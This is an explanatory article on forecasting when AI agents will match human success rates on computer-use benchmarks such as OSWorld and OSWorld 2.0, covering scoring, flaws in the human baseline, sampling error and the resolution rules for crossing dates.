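# Forecasting when AI will match human scores on computer-use benchmarks

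## Computer-use benchmarks and the forecasts made about them

A computer-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system has to carry out by operating software on a real or simulated computer, and a rule for scoring each task. The system gets an instruction in ordinary language, looks at the screen, and clicks and types. Its success rate is the percentage of tasks it completes in full. Several benchmarks also publish a human score, which is the success rate of people the benchmark's authors tested on the same tasks. Forecasters can then forecast the date when the best AI system will at least match the human score.

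The best-documented case is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released with several partners in April 2024. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a human score of 72.36%, from computer science students new to the software, and 12.24% for the best AI model tested. Forecasters spent 2024 and 2025 estimating when AI would close the gap, and their estimates can now be checked against the outcome. The first score above 72.36% that XLANG Lab has verified dates from December 2025, though the exact date AI passed the human score depends on which results one accepts.

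### One task, from instruction to score

One task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies from the Chrome browser. To set it up, the benchmark's software reads a configuration file, starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated inside another one) running Ubuntu Linux, and then adds the files and opens the programs the task needs. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, because people often want help at that point.

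The agent receives the instruction and an observation, usually a screenshot of the whole desktop. Some set-ups add the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen, or use it instead of the screenshot. The agent replies with a short piece of Python code, such as click(300, 540) to click at a point, write('text') to type, or hotkey('ctrl', 'c') to copy. The virtual machine executes the code and the agent gets a new screenshot. To delete the Amazon cookies, the agent might open Chrome's settings, find the stored site data, search for Amazon and press delete. The loop runs until the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or reaches its step limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps; later runs have mostly allowed 50 or 100.

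Scoring starts only after that. One function fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine, and another checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. The agent scores 1 if they are and 0 if not.

Xie and colleagues formalize the benchmark as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (everything on the virtual machine), a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T: S × A → S that gives the next state, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1]. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees the screen but not all the files and settings behind it. The reward comes at the last step and is normally 1 or 0, though the definition allows fractions. The success rate is the average reward over all tasks. Each of the 369 tasks therefore counts for about 0.27 percentage points, and the human score of 72.36% corresponds to 267 tasks.

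Because only the final state counts, an agent can use any method to reach it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that an agent could do about 15% of them using only a terminal, with no graphical interface, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. The result also depends on the quality of the checking script. In one task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%, but the script checks only that the zoom has decreased, so an unreadable 10% passes. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, a rate it considers typical of AI benchmarks.

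The full set has 369 tasks. Eight of them need Google Drive and often fail to start properly. The maintainers say on the benchmark's official site, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, that testers may drop these eight, so many results are based on 361 tasks. The tasks cover the operating system, office documents (LibreOffice's text, spreadsheet and slide programs), everyday programs (Chrome, the VLC media player and the Thunderbird email program) and two professional tools (the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP). Another 101 tasks involve several applications. Thirty of the 369 are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the point for each by recognising this and issuing FAIL.

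Most of these tasks are short. The students' median time was 111.94 seconds, although a fair number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI puts the median length at six actions and gives the example of filling the background layer of an open image with green. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions.

Two other benchmarks are often mentioned alongside OSWorld. WebArena has 812 tasks, all on websites. Xie and colleagues gave their students a sample of 100, and the students got 88% right. AndroidWorld's tasks use apps on an Android phone.

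### OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

Benchmarks that run on live software break over time as websites rearrange their pages, block automated visitors or remove buttons that tasks depend on. By mid-2025 outside users had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld, and a team of roughly ten people spent two months on repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repaired benchmark, which was released on 28 July of that year. Some of the faults had penalised correct solutions. For example, changing the background of VS Code was labelled impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension. XLANG Lab also moved the tests to a common cloud platform and began verifying results itself, because testers had been running their own altered copies of the tasks, which made their scores hard to compare.

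XLANG Lab and Epoch AI differ on how much the repairs changed the test. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checking scripts and altered instructions only where necessary. Epoch AI says most of the instructions changed too, and about another 10% have changed since the July release. Part of any rise in scores from before that release to after it may come from the repair of broken tasks. XLANG Lab continued to compare AI systems with the original study's human score of roughly 72%.

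OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a different test from the original OSWorld. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original tasks. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the reimbursement guidelines, uses an old-fashioned web portal, matches receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and finds an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by a second AI model.

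OSWorld 2.0 has two scores because pass or fail is a crude way to grade two hours of work. Each workflow has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average, which the scoring software tests against the final state of the computer. Full completion is the percentage of workflows in which every checkpoint passes. Partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some checkpoints weighted more than others. An agent that passed 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every workflow would have 89% partial credit and 0% full completion. At launch the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. Only full completion is a success rate in the same sense as the 72.36% human score on the original OSWorld.

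News reports have confused partial credit with full completion. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, presented 73% as the share of tasks that Simular's agent Sai completed, and compared it with 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are partial-credit scores. Steel's list of published results gives Sai a full-completion rate of 28.25%. OpenAI did not publish a full-completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, gave 27.34%.

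### The best scores from 2024 to 2026

The table tracks the record score on each version. Most of the OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the results that XLANG Lab has verified. The other three rest on developers' own reports. The blog Future Humanism (2026) relayed the score for GPT-5.4, and R&D World (2026) included the one for Claude Mythos Preview in a table. The third, 86.1%, is the top of a range that *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives for four recent models. An agent framework is software that plans, runs and selects the actions of one or more models.

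| Date | Version | System | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original OSWorld | GPT-4 | 12.24% | – |
| End of 2024 | Original OSWorld | Best result reported | 24.5% | – |
| August 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | CoACT-1 (agent framework) | 60.8% | – |
| October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Agent S3 with GPT-5 (agent framework) | 69.9% | – |
| December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (agent framework) | 72.6% | – |
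| March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.4 (single model) | 75% | – |
| April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Mythos Preview (single model) | 85.4% | – |
| July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (agent framework) | 90.2% | – |
| August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 (single model) | 86.0% | – |
| By September 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Highest of four single models | 86.1% | – |
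| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| August 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline set | GPT-6 Astra | not published | 72.6% |
| By December 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| November 2026 | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | not published | 89.3% |

Scores depend heavily on the test conditions as well as the model. On the verified list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% when it tried each task once, and 69.9% when it made ten attempts and picked one. The rise from 12.24% to 90.2% is mostly real progress, but it also reflects longer runs, repeated attempts and repaired tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, 90% may be close to the most a flawless agent could score, though lax checks raise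 scores.

Results from later in 2026 are harder to interpret because developers have largely moved to OSWorld 2.0 and to partial-credit scores. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for the offline set, the workflows that need no internet connection, in a release of the benchmark dated 8 August. Anthropic's 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 (41.7% full completion) comes from a run with modified tasks and grading, so it is not in the table. The highest full completion on unmodified tasks, 44.33%, appears on the results page of Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The same page lists a second run of the same model at the same effort setting that scored only 31.43%, and it doesn't explain the difference. The two runs may have used different releases; Steel warns that mixing releases is the main trap in comparing these results.

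Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) gives the newest figures, which are for version 2.1. The partial-credit scores are 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The same GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on the offline set of version 2.0, so about seven points seem to come from the change in version or test conditions. A trend line through the last two rows of the table would therefore be misleading.

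### What a forecast of a score or a date consists of

A probabilistic forecast is a distribution, which spreads 100% probability over the possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster in January 2025, when the best OSWorld score is 24.5%, might want to predict the best score on 31 December. (The numbers here are invented.) The forecaster gives a 25% chance each to a score below 40%, between 40% and 55%, between 55% and 70%, and above 70%. The median, which has half the probability on each side, is 55%. The quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability, are 40% and 70%. If F(s) is the probability that the best score is at most s, then F(40) = 0.25, F(55) = 0.5 and F(70) = 0.75.

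Two forecasters with the same median can give very different chances to a high score. The first forecaster, whose median is 55%, gives a score above 72.36% a bit less than a one in four chance, say 22%. A second forecaster with the same median but quartiles at 50% and 60% would give it a far smaller chance. The year ended at 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, which would be a mild surprise to the first forecaster and a serious one to the second.

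That question was about the score by a given date. Forecasters can also fix the score and predict when a system will reach it, which gives a probability distribution over dates. The first forecaster might put the lower quartile for reaching 72.36% in February 2026, the median in December 2026 and the upper quartile at the end of 2028. The last quarter of the probability covers every later date and the possibility that no system ever reaches that score. This possibility is one reason forecasters usually report a median date instead of an average. If "never" has any probability, the average does not exist, but the median does as long as "never" has a probability of less than half.

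The two questions meet at one point. The best score is a record, so it can only rise or stay where it is. It follows that the best score on day t is at least 72.36% exactly when the crossing date, the first day on which the record reached that level, is day t or earlier:

P(best score on day t ≥ 72.36%) = P(crossing date ≤ t)

The 22% from the score forecast is therefore also the forecaster's probability of a crossing by the end of 2025, which is consistent with a lower quartile two months later. A forecaster who gave 22% to the first question and 40% to the second would contradict themselves if both questions used the same benchmark version and the same rule about which results count.

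But one score forecast gives only one point on the distribution of crossing dates. To find the median date, the forecaster has to repeat the exercise for later deadlines until the probability of a crossing passes 50%. That requires an estimate of how fast scores will rise after the end of 2025, as well as the median score of 55% for that date.

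## What the human score measures

The crossing date depends on the human score as much as on the rise in AI scores. The calculations above use a fixed human score of 72.36%, but that figure comes from one test of a particular group of people, and other people would have scored differently.

### How students scored 72.36%

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt OSWorld's tasks, timed each task, and recorded whether the result was correct. The students had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the software. The total of 267 completed tasks is consistent with one graded attempt per task.

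The type of software made little difference. Success ranged from 70.51% on everyday programs to 75.00% on operating-system tasks, and tasks that involved several applications were no harder than the rest (73.27%). Success varied far more with how long a task took. The students completed 84.91% of the tasks that took less than a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of the longer ones. The longer tasks made up 31% of the total but accounted for 58 of the 102 failures. Some of them may have been slow because the student was failing, since someone who can't find the right menu spends minutes looking before giving a wrong answer.

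Xie and colleagues say little about why people made errors. They mention careless slips in repetitive work, such as copying and batch-editing spreadsheets, and difficulty with tasks suited to a short program, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds and printing the results. Epoch AI assumes the errors come from a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks, but notes that the original study didn't analyze them.

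One instruction, for example, asks for the first text box on a slide to be aligned to the right. This could mean aligning the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group, so it is unclear which box is first. A student who knew the program perfectly could therefore still fail. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the instruction was fatally ambiguous, and the other guessed the intended answer. Epoch AI takes the 72% as a sign that ambiguity spoils at most 28% of the tasks, though students may also have guessed right on some ambiguous ones.

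### The sampling error

For 267 successes in 369 attempts, the standard error is

√(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 68% to 77%, about 17 tasks either way. Since one task is worth about 0.3 points, the second decimal in 72.36% has no practical meaning.

The formula overstates the standard error by treating every attempt as equally likely to succeed, and understates it by treating attempts as independent. Some tasks are much easier than others, so the total would vary less between groups of students taking the same 369 tasks than the formula implies. Using the separate success rates for short, medium and long tasks lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.2 points. But each student probably did many tasks, so one weak tester would lower many results at once. If ten students did 37 tasks each, and the results of any one student had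 a correlation of 0.05 (these numbers are invented), the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 36 × 0.05 = 2.8. The standard error would then be 3.9 points, and the range would widen to about 65% to 80%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took a human test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. For OSWorld, the number of students and each student's score would be enough to replace the invented numbers above.

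None of this affects a forecast question that names 72.36%, because that number is fixed, but it does change what we can conclude when an AI passes it. Agent S3 scored 72.6% in December 2025, which put it ahead of the students by less than one task. To claim that AI does better than students of this kind in general, we would need a score of about 77%, which the record did not pass until April 2026.

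### Four meanings of "human level"

"Human level" on OSWorld could mean the score of the average tester, the score of an expert in the software, the best score among several people, or the highest score possible given the benchmark's faulty tasks. Only the first has been measured directly, so the figures below for the other three are rough estimates.

Experts should outscore the students most on the long tasks, where Epoch AI suspects the students spent much of their time learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. If experts completed the long tasks as often as the students completed the medium ones, and did no better than the students on the rest, they would score about 82% overall.

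*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to a test of experts. Two graduate students worked out the shortest sequence of actions for every task, using the forum answers and tutorials the tasks were drawn from. Where those were missing or unclear, they used the benchmark's own reference answers. They checked each other's work, carried out the actions on the virtual machine and passed all 369 tasks. Because they could look up the answers, their 100% is higher than an expert would score on a first attempt.

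The best-of-several score is the share of tasks that at least one person in a group completes. If three people each fail 27.64% of tasks, independently of one another, all three fail only 2% of the tasks and the group scores 98%. That estimate is too high because people tend to fail the same tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible for everyone and everyone is equally likely to pass each of the rest, the group scores 89%.

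How much faulty tasks limit scores is also uncertain. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, which suggests a limit near 90%. But the graduate students' score of 100% shows that a person who knows what the checking script expects can pass even a badly made task. In one task, the reference answer is 24.93 but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that does the sum correctly fails.

A faulty checker can make a perfect result look mediocre. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 676 tasks for Apple's macOS. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper by the developers of the agent of that name, reports that the official checker gave zero for all 12 clock tasks. Those tasks belong to a category of 44, so the most the agent could have scored there was 32 out of 44, or 72.7%, which is what it scored.

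The next table combines these thresholds with the record scores on OSWorld-Verified given earlier.

| Meaning of "human level" | Success rate needed | First record at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Average student, low end of the 95% range | 68% | October 2025 (69.9%) |
| Average student, as measured | 72.36% | December 2025 (72.6%) |
| Average student, high end of the 95% range | 77% | April 2026 (85.4%) |
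| Expert in the software (rough estimate) | 82% | April 2026 (85.4%) |
| Best of three people (rough estimate) | 89% | July 2026 (90.2%) |
| Ceiling if a tenth of the tasks are faulty | 90% | July 2026 (90.2%) |
| Every task, as in OSWorld-Human | 100% | not reached |

Defining the human score as the estimated ceiling instead of the average student's score delays the crossing by seven months. The delay is that short only because the record score rose by about 2.5 points a month over the period. At a quarter of that pace, the delay would have been more than two years. A forecaster in 2024 who didn't know how fast scores would rise had good reason to ask which human level a question referred to.

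### Human scores on other benchmarks

The students scored 88% on the 100 WebArena tasks, with a 95% range of about 82% to 94%, which does not overlap with the range for OSWorld. They were also faster on WebArena, with a median of 35 seconds per task. Since the test conditions were the same, most of the 16-point gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. An AI system that scores 80% on both benchmarks would be above the human score on OSWorld but below it on WebArena.

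The mix of tasks within a benchmark matters just as much. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 tasks, most of them from OSWorld, by how much the user leaves to the agent. At level 1 the user dictates each action. At level 2 the user gives only a goal, and the agent plans the steps under predictable conditions. Level 3 adds surprises such as pop-ups, and level 4 requires the agent to coordinate a long piece of work across applications.

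| Automation level | Tasks | Human score | UI-TARS-72B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: carries out dictated actions | 25 | 96.0% | 48.0% |
| 2: plans from a goal | 234 | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| 3: adapts to surprises | 115 | 65.2% | 1.0% |
| 4: coordinates long work | 42 | 59.5% | 0.0% |
| All | 416 | 71.9% | 11.4% |

The overall human score is almost the same as OSWorld's, but it would be 96% with only level 1 tasks and under 60% with only level 4 tasks. The AI model's success rate also falls much faster from level to level than people's. A system could therefore match the human total with a very different set of abilities. For example, a system that completed every task at levels 1 and 2, 40 of the 115 at level 3 and none at level 4 would score exactly 71.9%.

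On phones, the comparison may be losing its use for a different reason, which is that agents are running out of room to improve. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the MobileWorld benchmark, whose 201 tasks take 27.8 steps on average, as restoring room for improvement in phone tests. That implies that agents had little room left on earlier ones. Once agents are near the top of a benchmark, its human score is little help in forecasting what comes next.

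### Equal scores, unequal abilities

OSWorld could have a similar mismatch, because terminal commands and scripts can do all or much of the work in about 45% of its tasks. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A student would probably do this by hand or with a spreadsheet function, while an agent can write a few lines of Python. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download spreadsheet packages for such work even though nobody had given it a tool for running code. An agent that completed all of these tasks and only half of the rest would score 72.5%, just above the students' score.

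Whether that counts against the agent depends on the purpose of the forecast. A user who wants the spreadsheet filled need not care how the agent does it, but a company that wants AI to operate an old program with no scripting access would learn little from the 72.5%.

Most of the programs are also open-source software on Linux, while most people use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI doubts that this matters much, because skills learned on one operating system carry over to another and developers probably train on all the common ones. It says that, if anything, OSWorld scores may understate how well models use more popular software.

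*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the carry-over varies a great deal between models. Its benchmark has 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The tasks involve 3.45 applications on average, against 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on uncommon versions of Linux. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, uses the screenshots to decide which subgoals the agent completed. It agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal.

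| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M3 both score above the human score on OSWorld, where they are eight points apart, but the gap on OSWorld-Pro is 47 points. MiniMax M3 often misses the button it is trying to click, and only 39% of its clicks bring a subgoal closer, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. On the uncommon Linux systems, MiniMax M3 completes 10.1% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have little commercial reason to train on such systems, so the models would have to generalise from the usual Ubuntu desktop. OSWorld-Pro has no human success rate, so these results show a large difference between two models that had both reached "human level", but not how either compares with people on this benchmark.

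A single success rate also hides how reliable an agent is. An agent could score 74% by always completing the same 74% of tasks, or by having a 74% chance on each. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats consistent success on the same task as the main thing to measure. Fu and colleagues measured it on macOS, using Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an agent framework with a library of ready-made skills. The agent completed 73.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 85.2% at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. If every attempt at every task had an independent 73.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 99.5% and 29.5%. So the agent was consistent on most of the tasks it could do, but its results varied on about a quarter of all tasks. Some of this variation may come from the wording of the tasks. Fu and colleagues rewrote each of 169 original tasks in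 four versions with different wording and details, and the four attempts are probably these four versions, because 85.2% and 58.6% both correspond to whole numbers out of 169.

GPT-5.4 in the same framework completed 82.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts, close to Claude's result, but only 38.5% all four times. Nobody knows what share OSWorld's students would have completed all four times. They may have been inconsistent too, so the fairest comparison with their 72.36% is an agent's score on a single attempt.

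Agents have also been slow. Abhyankar and colleagues compared the published runs of 16 agents with their shortest human sequences, using a weighted efficiency score (WES):

WES = [ (1/n) Σ rₜ × hₜ/aₜ ] × (1 − f/S)

For each of the n tasks, rₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, hₜ is the number of steps in the human sequence, and aₜ is the number the agent took. The second factor penalizes wasted effort, where f is the average number of steps on failed tasks and S is the step limit. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but had a WES of 15.6%. Abhyankar and colleagues divide 41.4 by 15.6 and conclude that leading agents take 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The multiple is 4.3 if a person may perform several actions after one look at the screen. Both multiples include the penalty for failed tasks, so the agents were less wasteful on the tasks they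 completed than these numbers suggest.

The difference in time was larger than the difference in steps. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues think should take a person with introductory experience under 30 seconds. Those agents date from early 2025, and Aggarwal and colleagues now compare newer ones on time and cost as well as success. Agents could still reach human level later if the definition included the students' speed than if it were based on success alone.

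### The case for a modest, fixed threshold

These objections concern what it means for AI to pass the human score, but 72.36% is still a reasonable number to forecast. Xie and colleagues published it in April 2024, before the forecasts of 2024 and 2025, and anyone can compare it with a new score. There is no such test for "AI uses a computer as well as a person", and two forecasters could argue for years about whether it had happened. A modest threshold also lets forecasters check their predictions sooner. AI passed OSWorld's in less than two years, so they have already been able to find out how wrong they were.

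Forecasters can still use the human score as a reference point, even though the tasks have changed since the students took them, without claiming that an AI system that exceeds it equals a person. But it is a mistake to treat a forecast of when AI will reach that score as a forecast of something larger, such as the automation of office work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 11 points above the students, but completed only 20.6% of the much longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

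*OSWORLD 2.0* reports human performance as time and gives no human success rate, so the benchmark has no comparable human score. During quality checks, two people independently completed each workflow from start to finish, and the team revised or removed any that remained impossible or ambiguous. This suggests that people can do all of the workflows, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed on a single try, because the checkers were looking for faults in the tasks.

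A skilled person could score well below 100%, because full completion requires passing every checkpoint and each workflow has about 27. Someone with a 99% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, would complete 76% of the workflows. With a 98% chance, they would complete 58%. Newcomers might do much worse, given that OSWorld's students failed half of the tasks that took more than three minutes. The best full-completion score so far on unmodified tasks, 44.33%, could therefore already be above a newcomer's score but far below an expert's.

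Until someone tests people on the OSWorld 2.0 workflows under the same scoring rules, a question about "human level" on that benchmark has to specify a number, such as 75% full completion, and whose performance it is meant to represent. The 72.36% human score from the original benchmark is not a substitute, because it comes from different people doing much shorter tasks. The human times help with forecasts based on task length, but they don't measure success rates.

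## When an AI score counts as reaching the human score

A question about when AI will reach 72.36% also needs a resolution rule, the written conditions that decide the answer. Depending on the rule, AI reached that score on OSWorld as early as 21 October 2025 or as late as 20 April 2026. The dates differ because the scores near the threshold came from different kinds of system and different people measured them.

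### The candidate dates

Agent S3, an agent framework from Simular, came close to the human score in early October 2025, when it scored 69.9% by choosing among ten attempts with GPT-5. XLANG Lab verified the result and dates it 4 October, while Simular dates it 2 October in the *Agent S* release log and describes it as approaching human performance. The score was about nine tasks below the students' result, so it counts as reaching the human score only under a loose rule, such as one that accepts any score within the sampling error of that result.

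On 21 October the company AGI, Inc. posted 76.3% for its agent AGI-0. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) gives the exact result as 274.52 out of 360 and calls the agent superhuman. The benchmark has 369 tasks, but the agent would still have scored 74.4% if it had failed the nine left out. The training is a bigger problem, because the company says it used "synthetic and OSWorld tasks", which may include the test tasks. The score appeared on the official leaderboard for a while, but it is missing from the verified list that Yutori copied in August 2026. It counts only under a rule that accepts a developer's own measurement and does not exclude agents that may have trained on the test.

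Agent S3 also achieved 72.6%, now the best score of 2025. The system, described in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), made five attempts at each task with GPT-5 and five with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. XLANG Lab's verified list dates the result 11 December, Simular's release log dates it 15 December, and Simular's press release (Simular, 2025) came out on 16 December. A question about the exact day would have to specify which date counts.

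Agent S3's 72.6% beat the human score by the smallest possible margin. It equals 262 of the test's 361 tasks, assuming no partial points, and 261 would have been 72.30%, just below the human score. The students had also attempted the eight Google Drive tasks, but the published totals don't show how many of those they completed. Their score on the other 361 was 71.7% if they completed all eight and 74.0% if they completed none. Agent S3 matched or beat them on the same tasks only if they completed at least five of the eight. They would have completed about six at their usual rate on tasks with several applications, so Agent S3 probably beat them by one task.

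OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 with a score of 75.0%. The Italian trade publication Digitalic reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 is a single model, and it beat the students by nine or ten tasks. But OpenAI ran the test itself and the model isn't on the verified list, so the result doesn't count under any rule that requires outside verification.

### Who runs the test, and on what kind of system

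On the benchmark's official site, Xie and colleagues divide AI systems into general models, specialised models and agent frameworks. General models can do many things besides operate a computer, while specialised models were trained mainly for that purpose. All three types should count if the question is what AI can do by any available method, but including frameworks makes it harder to tell how fast the models themselves are improving. For example, the framework Agent S3 averaged 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and one attempt per task. Adding a second model and extra attempts raised its score by 6.6 points, to 72.6%.

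Independent testing matters most when a score is close to the threshold. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects published results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, which is above the human score. The model's verified result is 72.1%, about one task below the human score. Results can differ much more if testers connect a model to the computer in different ways. Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, while OpenAI reported 47.3%.

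A score can be listed as "verified" even if XLANG Lab didn't run the test. Normally the developer gives the lab the agent's code and permission to publish it, and the lab's team runs the agent. The model behind the agent can stay private. But the lab also lets institutions it trusts submit records of their own runs. A rule meant to require an independent run therefore has to include that requirement explicitly, since being on the verified list doesn't guarantee one.

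The number of runs also matters, because most entries on the list come from a single run. Agent S3 with GPT-5, making one attempt per task, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs of the benchmark. An agent with a true average of 71.5% and the same spread would reach the 72.36% threshold about 28% of the time with one run and about 81% of the time with the best of five. If developers can publish their best run, the record will cross the threshold before any system's average does. Basing the rule on the average of all runs can prevent this.

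A rule can also require that the public has access to the system. This requirement wouldn't change any of the candidate dates, because people outside the companies could use all four systems. It would matter for a forecast about the most capable models inside AI companies, which may pass a threshold months before anyone outside knows.

| Resolution rule | Crossing date | System |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result, whoever measured it | 21 October 2025 | AGI-0 (76.3%) |
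| Verified result, any method | 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (72.6%) |
| Verified result, one attempt per task | 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 (74.5%) |
| Single model, developer's own result accepted | 5 March 2026 at the latest | GPT-5.4 (75.0%) |
| Single model, verified result | 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) and Holo3 (80.4%) |
| Original tasks instead of OSWorld-Verified | unknown | no suitable result |

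### Ten attempts without the answer key

Agent S3's ten attempts look like an unfair advantage over students who had one. Whether they are depends on who picks the winner.

Under the measure called pass@k, an agent makes k attempts at a task, and the task counts as completed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own scoring script. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of completing the task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With ten attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time would pass 99.9% of the time. That rate is a poor measure of the agent's usefulness, because a user who gets ten different spreadsheets still has to work out which one is right.

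Agent S3 has to choose which attempt to submit without using the scoring script. It starts ten virtual machines in the same state and carries out the whole task separately on each. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker at the point of the click and an enlarged view of the area, which helps it notice, for example, that a click on "Save" missed the button. GPT-5 then reads the ten lists of changes, together with the first and last screenshots, and chooses one attempt, which is the only one the scoring script checks. This method is usually called best-of-N, here with N = 10.

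The October run with GPT-5 shows roughly how much the two methods differ. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed, and the judge picked a successful one 78.4% of the time. Given the overall score of 69.9%, all ten attempts must have succeeded on about 128 tasks and failed on about 74. Pass@10 would therefore have been (128 + 159)/361, or about 80%. Choosing at random would have scored about 62.6%, the single-attempt average, so the judge added about 7 points over random choice, compared with the 17 that the scoring script would have added. If pass@k counted, the crossing date would be early October 2025.

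Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also checked by hand the 35 mixed tasks on which the judge seemed to have chosen wrongly. They blamed the agent or the judge for only 12 of them, and concluded that on the other 23 the script had rejected a valid solution. With those corrected, the October score would have been 76.3%. But strict scripts also graded the students' answers, so regrading only the AI would be unfair.

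AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, had to decide which AI scores would count when it asked people to forecast the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. Its resolution rule also appears in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* The rule allowed tools, frameworks and similar techniques as long as they gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over the students whose results set the human score. AI Digest ruled out pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, because the students had apparently had one attempt each and no access to the scoring script.

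AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) applied the same rule to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It excluded the 71.7% score of OpenAI's o3 because that was the best of five graded attempts. It accepted the best of 128 graded attempts on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. RE-Bench's makers had also scored people on the best of several attempts, and the AI's total cost was below the human cost.

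Best-of-N is acceptable by this standard. AI Digest objected to using the scoring script to choose between attempts, and the script plays no part in choosing between these ten. One Manifold trader also considered best-of-N acceptable, but for a partly mistaken reason, arguing that the attempts share a plan and branch off partway through, when they are actually separate and complete.

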